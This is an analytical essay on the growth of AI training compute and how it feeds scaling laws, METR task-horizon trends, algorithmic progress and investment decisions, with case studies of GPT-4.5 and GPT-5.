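The number of chips used in training depends on how much developers choose to spend, but the chips also have to work together on one network. Most of the large training runs of 2012 to 2014 used no more than eight GPUs, partly because few people had the software and equipment to train on many. Between 2014 and 2016 researchers used 10 to 100, but gained less and less from adding more. Getting chips to work together has become a problem again at larger scales. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian,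 as saying that the company could not find enough compute for GPT-4.5 in a single cluster and had to spread the training over several.

### How much of the growth is money

Epoch estimates that the cost of training the largest models has grown 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, compute per dollar must grow about 1.43-fold a year. This is close to Epoch's separate estimate that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023.

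On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for more than three-quarters of the growth in training compute. A developer that had kept its 2020 budget could train with about nine times as much compute in 2026 as in 2020, instead of thousands of times as much. Even nine times may be an overestimate, because chipmakers would have had less reason to improve AI chips if nobody had been buying more of them.

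The price trend is also uneven. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell. A yearly average smooths out such jumps.

Spending on training runs cannot rise 3.5-fold a year for long. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost around $500 million. At that growth rate, a single run would cost about $260 billion in 2030. Epoch writes that current trends appear set to continue through 2030, but for spending that looks optimistic unless AI revenue grows almost as quickly.

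### Changes of slope

Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed sharply. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies were rushing to buy after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

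These chips also run finished models for customers, so sales can grow at a different rate from training compute. But training compute cannot grow faster than sales forever. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and new capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of new capacity doubles every year. A run that took 1 percent of one year's new capacity would need an entire year's new capacity less than seven years later.

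Run length has a limit too, and it comes from the speed of progress itself. Suppose that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. It can start early and train for a long time, or start later with better methods and cheaper chips. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Together, these make a year of training worth about 4.05 times as much if it begins a year later. A run of T years has to begin T years before the deadline, so what it achieves is proportional to

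T × 4.05^(−T).

This is largest when T = 1/ln(4.05), which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's central estimate of the longest worthwhile run is the same, with a range of 6 to 14 months. The limit is soft, since by this formula a 12-month run achieves 94 percent of the best result, though an 18-month run achieves only 70 percent. The formula assumes that the developer cannot change its methods during a run.

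Since 2020 the runs behind the largest language models have grown about 1.4 times longer each year. (The table's figure of 1.53 starts in 2018.) At that rate they will reach the limit around May 2027, though Epoch's range extends from 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in compute would then fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, and they are building the sites to house them. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

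No physical law fixes any of these rates. Developers limit the length of training runs based on an economic calculation about when to start, and a developer that expected algorithms to improve more slowly would rationally train for longer.

### GPT-4.5: on the curve and off the market

OpenAI used to raise compute about 100-fold with each full generation of its GPT models, so a half-step meant a tenfold increase. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the half-step after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at a third of their theoretical speed, the run used 1 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 5 to 20 times as much as GPT-4. Another Epoch AI list gives a much lower figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch inferred it from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average even for models whose compute is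 known.

Asked whether the returns from scaling were starting to shrink, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, answered, "No, we are seeing the same returns." He said OpenAI had projected GPT-4.5's performance from all the company's earlier models, and that the model performed as expected (Kantrowitz, 2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*).

Chen was promoting a new product that day, and OpenAI did not publish the projection, but an outside check supports the claim. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a curve of test scores against compute to eight Llama 3 models. Meta had released them within eight months of one another, so their methods probably differed little. When the curve was extended to ten times GPT-4's compute, GPT-4.5 fell on it or slightly above it. This evidence is much weaker than Marin's published forecasts because it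 uses test scores instead of loss and relies on another company's models. But it makes it unlikely that GPT-4.5 disappointed people because scaling had stopped working.

By the time it released GPT‑4.5, OpenAI had found cheaper ways to improve a model. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compared the new model with GPT-4o, an earlier general model, and o3-mini, a small "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers.

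| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, and human testers preferred its answers in 57 to 63 percent of comparisons. But Fortune (2025) reported that it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use, and the small model beat it on all three tests. OpenAI said from the start that it might not keep offering GPT-4.5 to software developers.

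OpenAI decided to withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API less than two months after releasing it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* set the date as July 14, 2025, and explained that the new GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many important tasks, at much lower cost and with less delay. GPT-4.1 scored 54.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. Its input price was $2 per million tokens, compared with $75 for GPT-4.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*.

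Demand, rather than engineering, limited the growth of training compute, as it had limited chips in the late 1960s. Even if a scaling law holds exactly, the next larger training run may not be worth its cost.

### Why GPT-5 used less

GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to train if it had followed the old pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI has not published the actual figure. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first main model in the series to use less than its predecessor. Epoch does not give a figure for GPT-5, so the estimates for GPT-4.5 provide only a loose upper bound.

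Epoch's explanation depends on the difference between two stages of training. In pre-training, a network learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers train it further on particular tasks, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for reasoning models made post-training far more productive, so that tripling post-training compute improved models at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

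Epoch illustrates this with round numbers for GPT-4.5, using $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. Tripling pre-training would add $400 million, while tripling post-training would add $4 million. By Epoch's rough estimate, the new methods also let a developer match the old performance with a tenth of the pre-training, for about $22 million in total.

This explains why OpenAI chose a smaller model, but the company could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a very large model takes many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as "a big disaster."

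Other developers did much the same. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of five times a year would have meant 56 times as much. The overall trend continued because Epoch counts the five largest runs of the time, whether or not they produced the best models, much as Moore graphed the most complex chips. Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶, each more than 20 times as much as GPT-4.

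Epoch expected the departure to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could raise post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 percent of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute in eight months, and after that a developer could not keep raising it without a much larger total. Epoch's estimate of average growth from 2020 to 2026 is still fivefold a year, although growth may have been slower in one or two of those years.

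### The compute behind the final run

Training compute usually means the compute used in the final run, which produces the model a company releases. Before that run, researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research compute went to final runs. They used press reports of OpenAI's spending and the documents that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, filed when they listed their shares in January 2026.

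| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are approximate, because Denain and Wu had to guess what the companies paid for chips and how efficiently they used them. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video model. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

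If these estimates are roughly right, a developer has a lot of freedom over the size of its final run. OpenAI could have tripled its spending on final runs in 2024 without buying more compute, by raising their share of its research compute from about 10 to 30 percent, and it could shrink them just as easily. It seems to have done the latter with GPT-5, whose final run was smaller even though Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

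Physical capacity was not the obstacle either. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single data center could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month.

Total compute is therefore a better guide to a developer's effort than the final run, and it has grown without pause. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, when it released the smaller GPT-5, rising from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to about 1.7 million. About half of the 2025 total served customers. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's compute spending has grown faster, about fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433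 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Developers cannot pay for this out of their profits, so the trend now depends on outside money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing is unlikely to be what stops the growth first. But spending has less room to grow than it did. In 2018 OpenAI used the world's entire hardware budget, $1 trillion a year, as an example of a distant limit, and by 2026 capital spending on AI alone was approaching that amount.

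## How compute growth becomes a trend in AI ability

A scaling law can turn a plan for training compute into a forecast of loss. In the law Kaplan's group measured in 2020, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, loss changes by a factor of g^(−0.05). Fivefold growth gives 5^(−0.05), or 0.923, so loss falls by 7.7 percent a year. The table repeats the calculation for two slower rates, using Epoch AI's estimates of growth in chip sales and in chip performance per dollar.

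| What developers do | Growth of compute per year | Fall in loss per year | Years to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep up the pace since 2020 | 5 times | 7.7% | 9 |
| Slow to the growth rate of chip sales | 2.5 times | 4.5% | 15 |
| Freeze budgets and buy better chips | 1.49 times | 2.0% | 35 |

All three rows use the same scaling law and differ only in the decisions about spending and chips. Later exponents, which apply only to the loss above the irreducible floor, give larger percentages, but those percentages depend on compute growth in the same way.

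Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) restates the 2020 law by defining accuracy as one divided by the loss, which means compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. On this view, AI has progressed impressively over time but poorly for the resources used, and the rapid growth of data centers is a cost of AI rather than an achievement.

### Better algorithms

Researchers also find ways to reach the same loss with less compute. Analysts usually treat this algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute. If new methods cut the required compute to a third, a developer gets three times as much "effective compute" from the same chips.

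Epoch estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about three each year. Combined with fivefold growth in physical compute, that makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year, so the loss falls by 12.7 percent a year instead of 7.7. Forethought points out that the exponent does not improve. Halving the loss still takes a million times as much effective compute, although each year's discoveries reduce the physical compute needed to provide it.

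If budgets were frozen, threefold algorithmic progress would still lower the loss by about 7 percent a year, nearly as fast as fivefold growth in compute does alone. How much a spending freeze would slow AI progress therefore depends heavily on whether algorithms kept improving.

### Lu's efficiency doublings

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, builds time into the scaling law directly. Lu assumes that a developer uses the same amount of electric power every year and that efficiency, the useful compute obtained from each unit of energy, doubles β times a year. The gains can come from better chips, less precise arithmetic, networks that skip unnecessary work, or software that keeps chips busy. After t years, the loss above the floor, as a fraction of its starting value, is

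X(t) = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) ÷ (β ln 2))^(−κ).

The expression in the outer brackets is all the compute accumulated so far, as a multiple of the first year's budget. κ is the scaling exponent, which Lu sets at 0.063. The table shows the result after ten years.

| Efficiency doubles | Compute accumulated, in first-year budgets | Loss above the floor, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 11 | 86 |
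| Every two years | 90 | 75 |
| Every 16 months | 347 | 69 |
| Every six months | about 756,000 | 43 |

Moore's law describes a doubling every two years. One estimate of algorithmic progress in image recognition between 2012 and 2019 is a doubling every sixteen months. Lu also mentions that the price of running a model at a given level of ability fell 280-fold over two years, or about four halvings a year, but warns that these measures are not directly comparable.

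Lu's earlier paper, *The Race to Efficiency* (2025), applied much the same formula to a target that needs about 3,000 times the starting compute. Without efficiency gains, a developer with a fixed power supply would take about 3,000 years to reach it. Doubling efficiency every two years cuts this to about 20 years, and doubling it every six months cuts it to about six years.

The formula adds each year's compute to the previous total, as if it all went into one model. Companies often train new models from scratch, so a series of equal one-year runs would bring no improvement without efficiency gains. The assumption matters less when efficiency grows quickly, because most of the total then comes from the last year or two.

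Lu's claim that scaling "requires" efficiency doublings is too strong for the years since 2020, when most of the growth in compute came from larger budgets. It is more convincing for the long run, since budgets cannot grow faster than the economy forever. Lu compares the need for doublings to Moore's law, but acknowledges that AI has no agreed pace for them.

### The length of tasks that AI can do

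Few people care about loss for its own sake. The best-known measure of AI ability over time is METR's "time horizon", the task length beyond which an AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through many steps) is more likely to fail than succeed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures it in four steps.

1. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of the successful attempts. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead.
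2. It has an AI agent try each task six times.
3. It fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for a task of any human length.
4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. The people who were timed on them had no background on the project, so an employee who knew it well would probably be faster.

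In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though growth seemed to have sped up in 2024. It was around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) repeated the estimate in January with 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
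|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly could have changed, because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023.

Forecasts based on the long-run rate soon proved too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made that January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24. Within weeks, METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 because so few of METR's tasks were long enough to test it.

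METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20 and adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

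### How much depends on the measure

When METR changed its tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Because GPT-4 is an early point on the trend line and GPT-5 a late one, the revisions made the line steeper, though the models had not changed. METR attributes the revisions to a slightly different mix of task difficulty. It had measured how long humans took on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

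Errors that affect every task equally distort the slope much less. If all the human times were double their true values, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertain human times and failed attempts. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The analysis could not rule out that METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

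A deeper problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that they are. For AI, 30-minute tasks were barely harder than two-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models crossed the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of their rapid gain in those years took little extra ability. This cannot explain why growth stayed fast afterward, once models had reached the harder range.

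Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has an even scale, on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement. If so, whether AI is improving exponentially depends partly on the measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, has risen in a straight line since late 2024, while METR's time horizon grew exponentially over the same months. The exponential trend therefore describes the horizon and may not describe AI ability itself. A change in slope is more informative if it appears in several measures at about the same time.

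### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how METR's trend might respond if developers stopped increasing compute so quickly. Becker works at METR. Their model has two parts:

- The time horizon depends only on effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by algorithmic progress.
- Algorithmic progress depends on the compute that researchers use for experiments, and ideas may get harder to find as they accumulate.

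If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to it. If training compute grows in step with experimental compute, the whole expression simplifies to

growth rate of the horizon = constant × growth rate of compute.

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. The researchers estimated the constant from OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when compute and the horizon both grew at roughly steady rates.

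They also tested whether the horizon follows a power law of compute. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families each contain models of several sizes built with nearly the same methods, so the differences within a family come mostly from compute. The points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes over about four orders of magnitude. The scaling exponent was about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute corresponds to tasks about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened slightly at the top, and they inferred most of the horizons from other tests.

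This exponent is nine times the one for loss, so a 10 percent fall in loss goes with a task horizon about 2.6 times as long. This estimate is rough because the exponents come from different models.

The exponent is also consistent with METR's original trend. Fivefold annual growth in compute and threefold annual progress in algorithms multiply to 15-fold growth in effective compute. The horizon then grows by a factor of 15^0.454, or about 3.4, each year. It doubles every 6.8 months, very close to the seven months that METR first reported. The table gives the doubling time for slower compute growth under two assumptions about algorithms.

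| Growth of compute per year | Algorithms still improve threefold a year | Algorithms slow in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 6.8 months | 6.8 months |
| 2.5 times | 9 months | 12 months |
| 1.49 times (frozen budgets) | 12 months | 27 months |

Whitfill and colleagues adopt the assumption in the last column. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, they forecast that AI would complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the existing trend. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because they come later, after more time at the slower rate.

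Relaxing the assumptions changes these estimates. If human researchers also contribute to algorithmic progress, and their number keeps growing, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays get longer, and AI reaches one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

These dates already look too late. A horizon of one working week in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach one month around the middle of 2027. The forecast assumed that a given growth in compute would keep producing the long-run rate of growth in the horizon, but the horizon has grown faster. Developers' compute has grown no faster since 2024 than before, so the extra speed must have come mostly from better methods, or from tasks that happen to suit them. In the model's terms, algorithmic progress sped up without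 a matching rise in compute growth.

Algorithmic progress is also the hardest term to measure. Whitfill and colleagues calculated it as the growth in the horizon that compute does not explain, much as Moore calculated cleverness. They estimated 3.5-fold growth a year, with a 95 percent range from about twofold to 37-fold.

### Reasoning models change the slope

The change of method is clearest in Epoch's index. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while non-reasoning models have improved by only 6 points a year.

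In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. Developers targeted these fields because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy to reward a model for getting them right. Epoch found no similar acceleration on a test that had not been a focus of such training, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

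METR's November update fits this pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Performance on real work may be even further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. Naam's benchmark-based estimate of the longest task that the best model could do with 80 percent reliability in September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap if staff ask for things nobody could do, and the 26.7 hours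 was converted from Epoch's index, but even a tenfold error would leave a large gap. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. The 3.6-month doubling time is best read as a measure of progress on well-defined, checkable tasks.

Google DeepMind also keeps an internal index of its models' ability. Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that this index had risen steadily and that one model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend. The company credited the extra gain to more compute and more organizational investment. If that is right, a decision about resources raised the model above the trend.

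### Can one decision bend the trend?

One can argue that none of this makes the trend fragile. Progress comes from chips, algorithms, data and money at several rival companies. With so many independent sources, no single one matters much, and bad luck in one tends to cancel good luck in another, so the total looks smooth.

Some of the evidence supports this. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that developers had greatly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning, and had completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, without producing any very large jump. He had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by then. Conversely, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 without visibly slowing METR's trend.

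Competition also limits how much one company can affect the record. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Without Astra, the top score would have been two points lower, or about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year.

But the sources are much less independent than they would have to be for the argument to hold. Reasoning training was a single idea, and within a couple of years it had more than doubled the slope of Epoch's index. It spread because rival companies copied one another. Competition therefore kept the trend going when one company fell behind, but it also spread a change in method to all of them.

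Money is also a shared source of growth. Effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and on a logarithmic scale larger budgets account for about 45 percent of that growth, better algorithms for about 40 percent, and cheaper computing for the rest. If every developer froze its budget at once, perhaps because investors had withdrawn, the growth rate would fall directly by about 45 percent, or by about 75 percent in total if algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. A freeze by one company would have little effect.

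No joint slowdown has happened since METR's record began, so nobody knows which figure is more accurate. Growth in AI chip sales dropped sharply after 2023, but the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year.

AI could make the trend less dependent on budgets. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that AI systems do enough of the research to speed up algorithms without more compute. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas, so a budget freeze would limit that work too, though probably by less than the last column of the table implies.

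## Belief in scaling laws as a cause of AI investment

Larger budgets account for nearly half of the growth in effective compute, and developers often cite scaling laws as their reason for spending more. If belief in these laws does increase spending, then forecasts of better AI help attract the money for the training runs that make those forecasts come true. The growth of compute would then be partly self-fulfilling, even though the relation between compute and loss is not.

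### From a fitted curve to a larger budget

The process has four steps.

1. Researchers train small networks, fit a curve to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of a much larger network.
2. Executives and investors accept the prediction and pay for the larger run.
3. The company trains the large network, and its loss lands close to the curve.
4. The result makes investors more willing to pay for the next run, which is larger still.

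Kaplan's group at OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, and in May the company announced GPT-3, with 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. The writer Gwern Branwen noted that year in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the loss had kept falling much as the small runs had predicted. According to Forethought, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both led research at OpenAI at the time, have said that discovering the scaling laws led them to build ever larger models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, that deep learning "got predictably better with scale, and we dedicated increasing resources to it."

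Investors describe the same reasoning. In Foundation Capital's *Has AI scaling hit a limit?* (late 2024), a venture investor calls the principle that intelligence comes from scale "almost an article of faith" and credits it with driving billions in investment. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that many developers and investors treat scaling laws as useful guidance for major investment decisions. They also warn that the laws are observed regularities that may fail beyond the tested range, and that they predict technical measures, not what customers will pay for.

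These statements are only moderate evidence of what caused the spending. Scaling laws are useful for persuading investors, as Moore's 1965 graph was for persuading potential buyers of integrated circuits, so a company might cite one to justify spending it wanted for other reasons.

Belief can influence the second and fourth steps but not the third. By 2026 OpenAI also included customers in its description of the process. Friar (2026), the company's finance chief, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that compute produces better models, better models attract users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for more compute, and that this cycle "compounds." OpenAI (2026) called this its "flywheel" when it announced in March that it had raised $122 billion. The scaling law covers only the link from compute to better models, and the rest of the cycle depends on what people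 buy.

### What the money is betting on

*Three Observations* (Altman, 2025) gave the most explicit argument for spending on AI. The first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. The third is that the value of steadily increasing intelligence grows faster than exponentially. Altman therefore saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future."

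By the first observation, each tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by one equal step. Whether the next step is worth buying depends on the value it adds. In this made-up example, value rises with each step either fivefold or by a factor that doubles each time (5, 10, 20, 40).

| Resources | Steps of intelligence | Value, fivefold per step | Value per unit of resources | Value, growing factor | Value per unit of resources |
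|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 25 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 125 | 0.13 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 625 | 0.06 | 40,000 | 4 |

Even though value grows exponentially in the fivefold case, investors should still stop, because each dollar earns less than the one before. Altman's conclusion therefore depends on the third observation, for which the essay gives no data. Investors would also find it hard to tell the two cases apart early on, because value is the same in both after one step.

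Friar's figures are a partial test. They cover OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electric power it draws, and its annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

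Revenue per gigawatt hardly changed, so a tenfold rise in compute came with a roughly tenfold rise in revenue. That is much better than the fivefold case, but it does not show value growing faster than resources. The evidence is also only three data points from one company, and the causation is unclear. Friar writes that more compute would have brought customers faster. But about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served customers, so customer demand must also have led the company to buy compute. Because both quantities grew exponentially, it is hard to separate cause from effect. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty separating Wright's law from Moore's.

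The largest bet in AI investment is that AI will do paid work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reviews evidence that developers could keep scaling, but notes that this does not show they will spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. As a reason they might, it cites wages, which make up more than half of the world's economic output. If output is about $110 trillion a year, AI that captured 1 percent of wages would earn roughly $550 billion a year. Whether it can do so depends on jobs and employers, which loss curves do not measure.

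### How scale can favor itself

The third step of the loop confirms that a transformer improves with more compute, but not that a transformer was the best use of the money. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplications they require, and the field neglected neural networks for about two more decades. Then researchers found that graphics chips built for video games did these multiplications well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

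In Hooker's account, Moore's law was partly responsible for the delay. A new chip took two or three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and ordinary processors improved so predictably that a specialized one could soon be obsolete. Confidence in Moore's law therefore discouraged development of the specialized hardware that later sustained neural scaling.

Neural networks now have the advantage. Chip companies need a design to stay useful for more than three years, so they build for methods they expect to remain in use. Unusual methods then run slowly on these chips. Hooker cites capsule networks, an alternative design for recognizing images, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialized AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers. Hardware built for them may lead researchers to neglect text diffusion models,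 which refine a whole passage at once and might be better in the long run.

Hooker acknowledges that nobody can easily tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. The eventual success of neural networks suggests that a good idea can recover from a period of unsuitable hardware, though ideas that never recovered would be missing from the record.

The preference for scale also affects what researchers study. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, call the "bigger-is-better" norm self-reinforcing. A few benchmarks define progress, and large models do well on them. Reviewers then ask for large experiments, which most universities cannot afford, so academics come to depend on companies for computing power. Most of the resulting research is about scale, and its results strengthen the norm.

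They also dispute how much scaling improves performance. On benchmarks for tasks such as segmenting medical images and detecting objects, performance stopped improving beyond a certain model size. On the kind of tables that businesses keep, methods based on decision trees predicted better than neural networks and ran much faster. In one study of epilepsy, simple statistical models predicted the results of surgery as well as deep learning did. These findings are good reasons not to use a huge model for everything, but they are less relevant to general-purpose models, whose makers want one system that can do thousands of tasks.

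Varoquaux and colleagues' argument about cost is better supported. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that methods that use more computation win in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. Varoquaux and colleagues reply that AI grew mainly because people spent more. Epoch's figures support this, since spending accounts for more than three-quarters of the growth in training compute.

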